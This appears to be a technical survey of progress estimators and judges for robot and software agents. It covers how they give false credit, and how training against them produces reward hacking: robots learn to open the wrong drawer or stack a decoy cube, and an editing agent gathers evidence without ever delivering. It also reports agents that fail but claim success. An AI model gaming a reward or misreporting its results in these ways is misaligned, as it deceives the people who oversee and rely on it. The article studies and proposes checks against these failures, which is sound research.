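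The same evaluators did much better when they only had to compare finished runs. In the 28 tasks whose attempts differed in completeness, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, while a random choice would have been right 44% of the time.

Final scores also worked for picking out completed runs. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to grade finished runs from 1 to 5. On RRM-Bench-1K, this model had the lowest F1 on setbacks of any robot evaluator in the single-camera comparison, at 0.072. Yet when Liang and colleagues kept the tenth of runs that it scored highest, 93% were complete, compared with 47% of a random selection. With Robometer, every run in the top tenth was complete.

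An evaluator can filter for successful runs without detecting when something went wrong, as long as the result is visible at the end. Keeping only the top tenth of runs also rejects most of the good ones. If 47% of all runs are complete, the top tenth can contain at most about a fifth of the complete runs.

Accepting more runs as successes is riskier when success is rare. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a November 2026 paper, describes an agent that had to build its own success detector and calibrated it on 16 runs. The detector then declared success on 699 later runs and was wrong on 91% of them. A detector can be wrong this often even if it correctly rejects most failures. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, a detector that accepts every success and 10% of the failures is also wrong in 91% of the cases where it declares success.

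Stricter instructions reduce such errors, but they can also make a detector miss more successes. The same paper cites a detector that accepted 26.1% of failed attempts in a can-moving task. Stricter instructions reduced this to zero on the test videos, but the detector then recognised only 68.8% of the successes.

### Step judges for text agents

Judges also give false credit to text agents, even though these agents leave a record of every action and camera angles are not a problem. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 runs of agents that answered questions, researched topics on the web, called software functions or handled customer requests. Two experts independently labelled each of the 8,509 steps. A step got +1 if it helped, 0 if it was neutral or exploratory, and −1 if wrong or harmful. Later steps that depended on a mistake also got −1 until the agent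 corrected it.

The experts agreed on 89.1% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion. Twenty language models that labelled the same steps were markedly biased towards positive labels and had trouble telling exploration from error.

The experts could consult labels from three leading models of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Those labels matched the final human labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps. By a rough calculation from the published shares, a judge that labeled every step as correct would match them on about 63%.

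Even perfect step labels can make a failed run look good. In the function-calling tasks, 64.3% of the steps in failed runs were correct. Averaging step scores would also reward the smallest agent for giving up. It had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it quit difficult tasks early and had less time to make mistakes.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines runs in which the agent fails but reports success. It measures judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen run that it should flag as more suspicious than one that it should not, so guessing gives 0.5. The best judge scored 0.64 on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The judges also rated runs in which the agent admitted failure as more suspicious than runs in which it wrongly claimed success. These judges are older than the general models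 in RRM-Bench-1K, so newer judges may do better.

The labels used to test judges also mark some failed runs as successes. AgentRewardBench contains web agent runs that people marked as successes or failures. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 of the runs marked as successes and judged eight to be failures.

### When failure looks like success

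The simplest cause of false credit is a failed state that looks like success. Lee and colleagues give examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics. A robot had to pull out a drawer but collapsed beside the handle, leaving the drawer closed, and the model gave the run 5 out of 5. When the robot did open the drawer, the model gave the run 2. In another task, the robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel. The run ended with the monkey hovering above the towel, and the model again gave it a 5.

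Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 robot episodes with human-checked grades. Their own larger model had the lowest average error, 0.665 of a grade, compared with 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. A model with an average error this low can still make serious mistakes. For example, a model that grades five runs perfectly but gives a sixth run, a complete failure, a 5 instead of a 1 has an average error of 0.67.

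The difference between success and failure can also be tiny. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) note that a gripper one millimetre out of place can ruin an attempt. They showed models pairs of frames from eight simulated kitchen tasks and asked which frame showed more progress. Gemini 3 was right 54.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The earlier methods they tested averaged 73% accuracy on frames more than seven seconds apart, but 56% on frames one to five seconds apart. Estimators that can tell the beginning of a task from the end may be almost useless for choosing between two nearly identical positions.

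For text agents, a lot of activity can be mistaken for progress, just as motion can. On AppWorld, judges took long sequences of requests as a sign of completion even if the agent had only read data. Reminding the judges that reading alone cannot complete a task that requires a change raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.394 to 0.537 but lowered Llama 3.3's from 0.505 to 0.384. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a similar problem in phone apps, where judges accepted a screen that only resembled the right one.

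Estimators can also report progress when the video does not show the task. RRM-Bench-1K includes 22 such videos. When the seven general models compared pairs of frames from these videos, six reported progress in 55% to 99% of cases, partly because the prompt allowed only "better" or "worse" as answers. When the models scored each of these videos as a whole, their scores hardly changed. That is reasonable when the task is not visible, although the benchmark counts it as a missed change. None of the 27 evaluators had a way to report that the evidence was insufficient.

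Additional camera views can help a model detect setbacks. On 205 clips with three synchronised views, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol all three at once and had it compare pairs of frames, and its F1 on setbacks rose from 0.348 to 0.514. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into a single image, did not improve.

### Requirements that nobody checked

The product in the wrong basket needs a different explanation, because the camera shows the basket clearly and the instruction specifies the right one. The estimator has to compare the two. RRM-Bench-1K separates this problem from poor visual perception. The general models detected falls in progress after a dropped object 10 to 36 percentage points more often than they reported falls overall. After a placement in the wrong destination, the difference was at most 4 points. Robometer did better on these errors, with a difference of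 19 points, but no robot evaluator detected more than half of them. There were only 54 such falls, but the pattern held for every general model and both ways of prompting.

Judges of phone agents make the same mistake when a task asks for the "nearest" or "cheapest" option, a particular date or a quantity. They also accept runs that complete only part of a request. People make such mistakes too. In one of the eight web runs wrongly marked as successes, the agent had to find a product whose picture was a desktop screenshot. It chose one with a mobile screenshot, and the original annotators accepted it.

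Giving the judge more text does not necessarily solve this. On τ²-bench, adding the full task specification changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC from 0.640 to 0.632, so the judge had the requirements but did not use them effectively.

Some tasks require steps to be done in a certain order, and a correct final state cannot show whether the agent followed it. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a set of 987 test cases for step judges, therefore counts skipping a milestone or reaching a later one too early as an error.

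### Damage on the way to the goal

In the remaining cases, the estimate of distance may be right. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, describe a robot told to lift a lid off and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but it also keeps getting closer to the table, and the scores from all three reward models they tested stay high. In another video, a robot pours nuts from a cup onto a plate and spills some beside it, while the scores from two of the models keep rising.

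The instruction about the lid mentioned the bowl, but instructions often don't mention the thing that goes wrong. Tian and colleagues give the example of a robot that tears a napkin while folding it. If the task is only to fold the napkin, the remaining distance is zero, and a perfect estimate of cost-to-go would also be zero. A better estimate of distance therefore couldn't expose the tear, though it could in principle expose the two swapped tiles.

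Tian and colleagues used RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites run robot policies and grade the results. They measured how often the three models ranked two attempts at a task in the same order as the human evaluator. Guessing would give 50% agreement. The models reached 72% to 77% for picking up and placing objects, the low to mid 60s for pouring and turning objects, and 52% to 62% for using tools.

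Unsafe behaviour explains only some of this decline. The human grades also reflect how much of the task the robot completed and how well, and tool use is harder to judge in each of these respects. Tian and colleagues also summed each model's scores over the whole run. For a model that returns a progress level for each frame, this total depends on the run's length as well as how it went.

Tests based on the final state miss the same kind of error in text agents. The original τ-bench compares the database after a run with the correct one. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites two studies which found that such checks pass runs that broke the required procedure or returned nothing. For example, an agent could refund the right amount without first confirming the customer's identity, and the database would still be correct.

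### Showing estimators real failures

Tian and colleagues attribute much of the false credit to robot training data, which consists mostly of successful demonstrations because developers filter out failures or keep them private. They also argue that people judge such behaviour accurately without force or touch signals, in reply to the objection that models need these signals and cameras cannot capture them.

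They tested their explanation by adding examples of failure to the prompt of GVL, which asks a general model to score shuffled frames. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos to the descriptions improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks, but not on tool use. When the examples also included scores for each moment of the failed run, agreement improved by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. They used human preferences on the same tasks to help choose these scores, so the improvement might be smaller on tasks that nobody has graded.

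Sudhakar and colleagues found a similar effect in training. A model trained only on successful runs was 88.6% accurate overall at comparing frames, but on pairs of one success and one failure, its accuracy was 26% lower than that of a model also trained on failures. The training failures came from the same policy that the model would later evaluate, and another policy might fail in ways that this training does not cover.

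Artificial failures are easier to produce, but the evidence for them is less clear. Lee and colleagues made theirs by pairing successful videos with instructions for other tasks and by cutting videos short. Training their smaller model without these examples raised its average error from 0.845 to 1.450 grades. They interpret this as evidence that a general estimator needs a wide variety of failures. However, most of their test set contains failures made the same way. On the RoboArena part, where the failures are real, the error was 0.797 without the artificial examples and 0.806 with them. The model had also trained on real RoboArena failures, which may have been enough for this part of the test.

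### Describing a run before scoring it

An estimator that is told the task may be biased toward seeing it done. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score progress at "unfolding the shirt". The model didn't report the mismatch. It wrote a short program that gave higher scores when more pixels changed between frames, so any movement counted as progress.

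Their remedy, describe and assess, separates observation from judgment:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, watches the video and lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones.
2. A second call to the model receives the video and this list but not the instruction, and describes what the robot does.
3. A third call receives the description and the instruction. It first writes down what the finished task should look like, then scores each moment against that criterion.

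Without the list of objects in step 1, the description often left out the object that mattered or named it too vaguely, and the method did worse than a single prompt with a written success criterion.

Memmel and colleagues tested the method on 54 runs of their own, half of them failures, and measured how well the final scores ranked the attempts. With Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model, describe and assess reached 0.67 on a scale from −1 to 1. A direct prompt to the same model reached 0.44. Robometer, which had trained on robot data, reached 0.56, and TOPReward reached 0.24. (TOPReward asks a model whether the video matches the instruction and uses the probability of the answer "True" as its score.)

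One of these tasks was to hit the enter key. In the failed attempt, the gripper stopped close to the key without pressing it. Describe and assess scored the failed attempt near zero and the successful attempt near one. Robometer gave both almost the same score, and RoboReward scored the failure as a success.

The method generally performed better with better underlying models. On an outside benchmark, its ranking score was 0.734 with Gemini 4 Argon. In a test on a real robot that kept grasping an ice cream cone instead of fruit, the method gave no credit for the wrong object, and training on its scores raised the success rate from 10% to 100%.

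However, the method depends on an accurate description, and withholding the task does not guarantee one. When Lee and colleagues asked Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 only to describe the video of the closed drawer, it produced an incorrect description in which the gripper closed around the handle and dragged the box along. An assessor reading that text could not detect the mistake. Memmel and colleagues also acknowledge that words convey exact distances and positions poorly, and those details separated the near-misses in the kitchen tasks from successes.

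The describe-and-assess method mainly helps with misleading appearances and unchecked requirements. It can penalise damage only if the description mentions the damage and the success criterion rules it out. For example, if the criterion is only that a napkin is folded, a folded napkin with a tear in it would still get full marks.

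## What happens when an agent is trained against the estimate

The tests of false credit used runs that robots and agents had already produced. Training changes which runs they produce, and it can make the failures that the estimator overrates more common. Training is called over-optimisation when it keeps raising the estimator's score while true success stalls or falls. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from competition mathematics, in which policies trained on step scores reached rewards above 0.9 while their accuracy stayed below 4%.

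### Three rounds in a text game

An early result for language-model agents comes from Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*. The method, the earlier of the two called AgentPRM, repeats three stages:

1. Run the current policy several times on each task. For every action taken in a given state, average the final rewards of all runs that passed through it, with a discount for delay.
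2. Train a process reward model, Q(s, a), to predict these averages.
3. Train the policy to take actions that the model scores highly, then go back to stage 1 with the new policy.

The third stage maximises

expected Q(s, a) − β · KL(new policy, previous policy)

The KL divergence measures how much the new policy's choices differ from the previous policy's, and β controls how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty is needed because Q describes the previous policy's runs and becomes less reliable as the new policy moves away from them. Real outcomes affect training only through the averages in stage 1, so during stage 3 the policy learns from the estimate alone.

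Choudhury tested the method on ALFWorld, the text simulation of household chores, with at most 30 actions per task. The policy and the estimator each had 3 billion parameters. The table gives success rates on 134 tasks unlike those in training. For the last column, the policy proposed 16 responses at every turn and the agent used the one the estimator scored highest.

| Policy | On its own | Best of 16 at each turn |
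|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

Most of the gain came in the first two rounds, and the third added only three tasks. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger commercial model of the time, solved 76.1% with the same prompt.

The first two rows used the same estimator. Using it to select actions added 3 points for the untrained policy but more than 10 for the policy after one round, because an estimator can only pick a good action if the policy proposes one. Too little exploration also limited the training. When half the states in the first round came from an expert's runs, the policy reached 82% with no change to the estimator. When the policy was prompted to try different strategies during training, it reached 84%.

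### The score rises while success falls

In each round, the success rate climbed and then levelled off. Choudhury attributes this to the policy exploiting the estimator in situations outside its training data. In a run whose estimator had learned from 10,000 rollouts, the success rate began to fall after about 400 training steps, dropping from 82% to 70%. Meanwhile, the average process score on validation tasks kept rising, so anyone watching only that score would have thought the agent was still improving.

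Training several estimators and watching for disagreement can fail as a safeguard. The estimators might give different scores in situations they weren't trained on, which would serve as a warning. Choudhury trained an ensemble on different parts of the data, but every member's score kept rising, so it gave no warning. The members had all learned from the same policy's runs, so they probably made the same errors.

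Retraining the estimator on the latest policy's runs helped more, and the success rate began to rise again. These runs include ones that the old estimator overrated, and training on their real outcomes corrects the scores. Each retraining requires new rollouts and an outcome check that catches the failures.

Chat models provide clearer evidence of how much retraining can achieve. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chat model against a reward model, which is trained to score responses by how much people prefer them. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a large reward model in place of the human judges, so they could measure the true reward throughout. In each of four rounds, they collected new preferences on the latest chat model's responses, retrained a much smaller reward model and trained the chat model against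 it. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but remained after the fourth, and for most methods the gains became small after the third.

Pooling the preferences from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives, such as using only the newest. This probably matters for agents as well, because an estimator trained only on the latest policy's mistakes could stop detecting earlier ones. Starting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, although it left less room for improvement. Policies that built on the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Choudhury builds each round on the previous policy, so it would be risky to carry a policy into the next round after its success rate has started to fall.

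Another remedy is to mix in a more dependable estimate. In a further test with 10,000 rollouts, the policy dropped from 64% to 32% before it recovered. Choudhury then changed the estimator's training target to

½ Q(s, a) + ½ A(s, a)

where A is how much the action improves the expected reward of a fixed reference policy. Success now rose steadily to 82%, although the reference policy itself succeeded only 65% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the reference policy's values came from about 70,000 rollouts.

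### Good steps that never finish the job

Keeping the real outcome in the reward does not prevent the problem. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. The tasks ranged from choosing shots to a "fine cut", in which the agent adds sound and transitions. One model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every action from the history and the result of the action. The finished edit got a separate outcome score, from automatic checks, another Gemini model or both. Each action's credit was

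outcome credit + λ × process credit

with λ fixed at 0.5, or held at 0.5 for the first 20 updates and then lowered to zero by update 30. All agents trained for 50 updates.

| Training | Overall score | Fine-cut score | Turns per run | Runs cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 41.7 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 45.1 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and process, λ fixed | 0.334 | 0.239 | 82.4 | 44.1% |
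| Outcome and process, λ lowered to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 56.9 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent inspected more frames, reasoned longer and called three times as many tools as the outcome-only agent. These habits can be useful, but late in training the agent often used up its budget gathering evidence and never delivered an edit. A judge that scores one action at a time can reward another inspection on every turn.

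Lowering λ kept much of the early benefit. HuRL uses the same idea, raising its own λ to rely more on real rewards. The gain over outcome-only training came mainly from the fine cut, the longest task. On the three shorter task types, the two methods scored about the same. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a single outcome reward is a poor guide on long tasks because good and bad turns are mixed. In the untrained model's fine cuts, 17% of turns were helpful and 36% were harmful, whereas at most 12% were harmful on the other tasks. But the fine cut's outcome score comes entirely from a language model acting as judge, so that part of the gain depends on how that model rates quality.

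Training on learned scores also works in some settings without a schedule. *PRO-CUA* (2026) trained agents to operate a computer by sampling several actions in the same state and rewarding those that a step scorer accepted. The agents succeeded 36.6% to 36.8% of the time, a small lead over the 34.7% achieved with rewards based on fixed rules. The scorer only had to tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones in the same state. For software agents, *SWE-RM* (2025) reports that training with a learned scorer raised the first-attempt success rate by 3 points over training with feedback from running tests. It also found that a scorer that could pick the best of several attempts was not necessarily useful for training. The scorer also had to separate good attempts from bad ones across the whole range, and its scores had to match the real chances of success. Even that may not be enough if the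 scorer cannot recognise a small group of the bad attempts.

### The wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) reports such a group in a simulated robot task. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, and the upper drawer was already partly open. A run counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The simulator recorded the true position of every drawer, so the team could measure outcomes without relying on a reward model.

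They trained the robot's policy on the final success probability from Robometer, the evaluator that learned partly by comparing pairs of robot videos. Other runs used a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, or the training recipe published by Robometer's developers, which rewards predicted progress at every step and ends an attempt once the predicted chance of success exceeds 0.6. For comparison, they also trained on the simulator's own completion signal. This is also a progress score, but the simulator measures it exactly, as the distance the middle drawer ended up open divided by the required 54 mm.

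Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test runs and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's own recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

These are averages over five training runs each for Robometer and true completion, and three for each other reward. Every Robometer run increased both successes and wrong-object failures. With three further runs for each reward included, training on Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than training on true completion, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 12 points.

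Unlike in Choudhury's case, the success rate never fell, so a developer who tracked it alongside the score would have seen both rise. Total failures dropped from about 83% of runs to 73%, but the share that opened the wrong drawer grew from 14% to 25%, and those runs score almost as high as successes. An overseer who reviewed only low-scoring runs would therefore have missed more failures than before, even though the robot failed less often.

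The effect also appeared on a real robot arm, a Franka Research 3, in a matching set-up. Luo and colleagues ran the original policy and policies from three simulated training runs for each reward, with 120 trials in each condition and no further training on the robot.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
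| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has an interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is clear but its size is uncertain. The 2.5-point difference in success could easily be due to chance.

### How a good average hid the error

Robometer looked accurate before training. On the original policy's runs, its AUROC for separating successes from failures was 0.850, meaning that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. It had also given little false credit in RRM-Bench-1K. But when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-object failures, the AUROC was 0.539, close to chance.

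The overall figure is a weighted average of two comparisons. Of the 424 failed runs, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, in most of which the robot had made little progress. Successes outscored these other failures 91.4% of the time. The overall AUROC is therefore

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, which would make the first AUROC 0, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

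To find out what Robometer had missed, the team rescored stored videos with different instructions. Scores fell to nearly zero when the instruction was to pick up a cup. But when the instruction was to open the top drawer, runs that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than runs that had opened the top one (0.60). Robometer detected that the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer. Subtracting the score for the wrong instruction from the score for the right one did not help, because most wrong-object failures then ranked above successes.

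### Which outcomes grow

An outcome does not have to score higher than success to become more common. It only has to score higher than the outcomes it can replace. Luo and colleagues derive this from the standard form of training with a KL penalty, the same kind of penalty that Choudhury uses. If the policy reaches the best trade-off between score and penalty, the new share of each outcome is proportional to

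p · exp(r/β)

where p is its share before training, r is its score and β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β allows the policy to change more.

In an invented example, a robot succeeds in 17% of its runs, handles the wrong object in 14% and fails in other ways in 69%. Every successful run gets a score of 0.8, every wrong-object run gets 0.75 and all other failures get 0.2, with β set to 0.5.

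| Outcome | Share before | Score | p · exp(r/β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.8 | 0.17 × 4.95 = 0.84 | 34% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.75 | 0.14 × 4.48 = 0.63 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.2 | 0.69 × 1.49 = 1.03 | 41% |

The products add up to 2.50, and dividing each by this sum gives the new shares. The share of successes doubles, but the share of wrong-object failures nearly doubles too, even though the estimator correctly ranks them below successes. Both outcomes score well above the pre-training average of 0.38, so their shares grow while the combined share of the other failures shrinks.

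In practice, scores vary within each outcome. When the penalty is strong enough that the policy changes only a little, an outcome becomes more common if its mean score is above the mean of the runs it competes with. When the penalty is weak, the highest individual scores matter more. The next table repeats the calculation with smaller values of β, and also with the scores for success and the wrong object swapped.

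| β | Correct ranking: success | Correct ranking: wrong object | Swapped: success | Swapped: wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 25% | 31% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 33% | 42% | 57% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 9% | 91% |

If the ranking is correct, moderate optimisation makes the wrong-object failures more than twice as common before very strong optimisation removes them. If the scores are swapped, success also rises at first, but then collapses. A rising success rate early in training therefore does not distinguish the two cases.

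Luo and colleagues saw the collapse in a simpler version of the drawer task, where training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steer the policy. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Across 26 settings with this kind of training, covering two tasks and two reward models, the formula's predicted changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes. The team set β to match the score gain each run had reached, so the formula did not forecast how large the effect would be.

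The formula is only approximate for full training, because it redistributes behaviours the policy already shows, while training can also create new ones. On the main drawer task, it predicted an increase of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, compared with a measured increase of 10.2 points over all eight runs.

### A prediction made before training

A second task was a stricter test. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a cube of another colour nearby as a decoy. The untrained policy chose mostly by position, so it largely switched cubes when the two changed places. Stacking the decoy therefore competed directly with stacking the red cube, so it mattered which of the two scored higher.

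When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube that was. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that training would increase wrong stacks only when the near-red decoy was in the second position. In a third arrangement, the target was again in the first position, but training alternated between the near-red decoy and a blue one, which Robometer distinguished from the target much better. Because the policy used the same preferred position for both decoys, the team expected that the clearly higher scores for the target in the blue cases would train the policy to choose the target in the near-red cases too.

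| Position of the target | Decoy | Prediction for wrong stacks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | near-red | increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | near-red | no increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | near-red or blue | no increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the last two arrangements, success rose to 88% and 84%. The first two rows have the same robot, cubes and reward model and differ only in where each cube stands. A developer who tested only the second arrangement would have concluded that Robometer was a good reward for this task.

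### Checking a reward before training

The rule leads to a check that a developer can do before any training:

1. Run the untrained policy once on the test situations.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the runs with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they compete with.

On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other run, so its score is compared with the average for all runs. Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.61 and all runs 0.32, which is a clear warning. RoboReward-8B gave 0.95 and 0.79. The check takes 120 to 512 runs, while each training session on the drawer task took 5,040. A simulator can supply the labels, and on a real robot a person can label that many videos by hand. Wrong-object failures also scored higher on the real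 robot's videos, where the original policy's averaged 0.59 and all its runs averaged 0.10.

The check was right in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues trained the full policy, and they had made seven of the nine predictions before training. But the nine studies come from one team, cover two tasks, and share most of their reward models and starting policies. Arunkumar and colleagues used a similar audit on flawed scores for written explanations, which also predicts from the reward's errors how training will go wrong.

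Choosing the right comparison also takes some knowledge of the policy. In the second cube arrangement, wrong stacks scored 0.52 on average, compared with 0.34 for all runs and 0.73 for correct stacks. Comparing wrong stacks with all runs would have raised a false alarm. The developer also has to know which kind of failure to label. If the untrained policy never makes a certain mistake, the developer has no runs to use in predicting whether training will teach that mistake.

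### Putting the other objects back

If the check rejects a reward, training less aggressively does not solve the problem. In the drawer runs that the team evaluated during training, wrong-object failures grew from one checkpoint to the next as the policy moved further from its starting point, so stopping early only reduced the increase. Adding a classifier trained on the simulator's success labels did work. In a drawer study that began from a different policy, multiplying Robometer's score by the classifier's raised success by 15.5 points with no measurable change in wrong-object failures. But the classifier was trained on 384 labelled runs of the same task, and developers use a general reward model partly to avoid such labelling.

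Luo and colleagues also devised a fix that needs no labels. In a wrong-object failure, the score comes from the robot moving something the instruction doesn't name. After each simulated run, they restored the state recorded for each of the eight video frames, put every unnamed object back where it had started, and rendered the frame again. Robometer then scored the edited video. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new frames showed that drawer in its original position, so the run appeared to show no progress.

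On the drawer task, the average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes still scored above 0.6. The new average for all runs was 0.27. Training on the repaired reward raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the wrong-object failure rate by 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion. In the cube arrangement where Robometer had raised wrong stacks to 69%, the repaired reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, 10.8% of trials with the new policies were wrong-object failures, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on the original scores. Success rates were about the same.

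Two control experiments show that the improvement depends on moving the objects back. When the team rendered the frames again without changing anything, wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks. When they instead gave no reward to any run in which an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm, successes on the drawer task fell from 88 to 25 out of 512. Nearly every successful run nudged another drawer slightly, so the stricter rule withheld reward from successful runs too.

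The repair requires a simulator that can restore and change past states, although the trained policy can then run on a real robot. It also requires a list of the objects named in the instruction. For software agents, a similar repair might undo changes to files outside the task before scoring the result, but the developer would need to know in advance which files it may revert. Such a list could omit something the agent has to change to complete the task. For example, if a robot must move a box to open a drawer, but the instruction mentions only the drawer, the repair would put the box back in front of the drawer in the edited frames and might lower the score of a correct run.

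Resetting unnamed objects also removes evidence of damage. If the robot knocks over a glass while opening the right drawer, the edited frames show the glass still standing. The repaired reward no longer gives the robot credit for moving the wrong object, but it cannot penalise the robot for breaking one. That would require a separate check of the original video or the simulator's records.

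## Using the estimate to choose, stop or call a human

Luo and colleagues' robot learned to open the wrong drawer because training rewarded it for high progress estimates. A developer can instead leave the policy unchanged and use the estimate only to pick among attempts, stop a run or call a person. The agent then fails as often as before, but the estimate affects which attempts the system delivers and which failures a person sees.

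### Choosing among several attempts

In best-of-N selection, the system runs the policy N times on the same task and submits the attempt with the highest score. This helps when the policy sometimes succeeds and the estimator scores successes above failures, as it did for Choudhury's household agents. But each extra attempt could also be a failure that the estimator scores too highly.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 30% of attempts and fails in an obvious way in 68%. In the other 2%, it produces a failure that scores higher than any real success. The system submits a correct result only if the attempts include at least one success and no overrated failure, which has a probability of

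0.98^N − 0.68^N

| Attempts (N) | Chance of submitting a correct result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 8 | 81% |
| 32 | 52% |
| 128 | 8% |

Sampling more attempts mostly turns up successes until the eighth, and after that mostly failures that the estimator overrates. This is probably why a wider search lowered the success rate of an agent guided by an outcome scorer in Xi and colleagues' WebShop experiments. Choosing among attempts, unlike training on the estimates, doesn't make the policy produce overrated failures more often, so sampling fewer attempts limits the harm.

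A system that picks the highest-scoring attempt will pick one even when every attempt has failed. Having the highest score out of eight attempts is therefore not evidence of success, and the system needs a separate test to decide whether to accept the result.

### A score from a model before and after training

Most progress estimators need labelled runs, but *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a score from two versions of a language model, saved before and after reinforcement learning. Training makes actions that tended to lead to reward more likely, so the change in an action's probability carries information about how good the action is.

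The derivation assumes training with a KL penalty of strength β, which keeps the new policy close to the old one, called the reference. Let Q(s,a) be the expected future reward from action a in state s, minus later penalties. In each state, the ideal policy maximises

expected Q(s,a) − β · KL(new policy, reference)

The solution has the same form as the rule that Luo and colleagues used to predict which outcomes become more common:

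π\*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp( Q(s,a)/β ) / Z(s)

Here π\* is the trained policy, π_ref is the reference, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The value of the state, V(s), equals β log Z(s). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

β log [ π\*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ] = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the action's advantage, the same kind of difference that AgentPRM estimates as progress. Oh and colleagues call it the progress advantage. If training raised the probability of a click from 10% to 30%, the logarithm of the ratio is log 3, or about 1.1. If training lowered the probability from 40% to 10%, the logarithm is about −1.4. The value of β is usually unknown, but it multiplies every score equally, so it doesn't affect their order.

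Earlier work interpreted the same ratio as the reward for a step. That is valid when a model only writes text, because each word leads to a predictable next state. When a customer replies or a web page loads, the next state is uncertain, and the differences between V(s) and the expected value of the next state no longer cancel over the run. The advantage avoids this problem because Q already averages over everything that might happen next. The score therefore doesn't depend on how a decision happens to turn out, so a sensible request to a website gets a high score even if the website then crashes.

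The equation is exact only if training reached the best trade-off between reward and penalty, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can hardly check this for public models. They extend the argument to training methods that have no KL penalty but limit how far each probability can change. The extended argument shows that the trained model stays close to the reference, but not that it reaches the best trade-off. The score also depends on the reward used in training. If that reward favoured a certain kind of failure, actions that lead to that failure will have a high progress advantage.

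A language model's action in this derivation is a single token, so the token scores have to be combined into a score for the whole run. For selecting runs, averaging the token scores within each step and taking the lowest step average worked well. For predicting success, taking the highest token score in each step and averaging over the steps worked better. Oh and colleagues chose the best combination for each use, which probably inflates the results, although they report that one fixed combination still beat the alternatives.

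### Selecting runs and predicting failure

The team drew eight attempts per task from two small models, Gemma4-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. The table gives success rates in percent, with Gemma first. The "most likely output" column reports a single attempt in which the model always chose its most probable next token. ThinkPRM-14B is a process reward model trained on reasoning problems.

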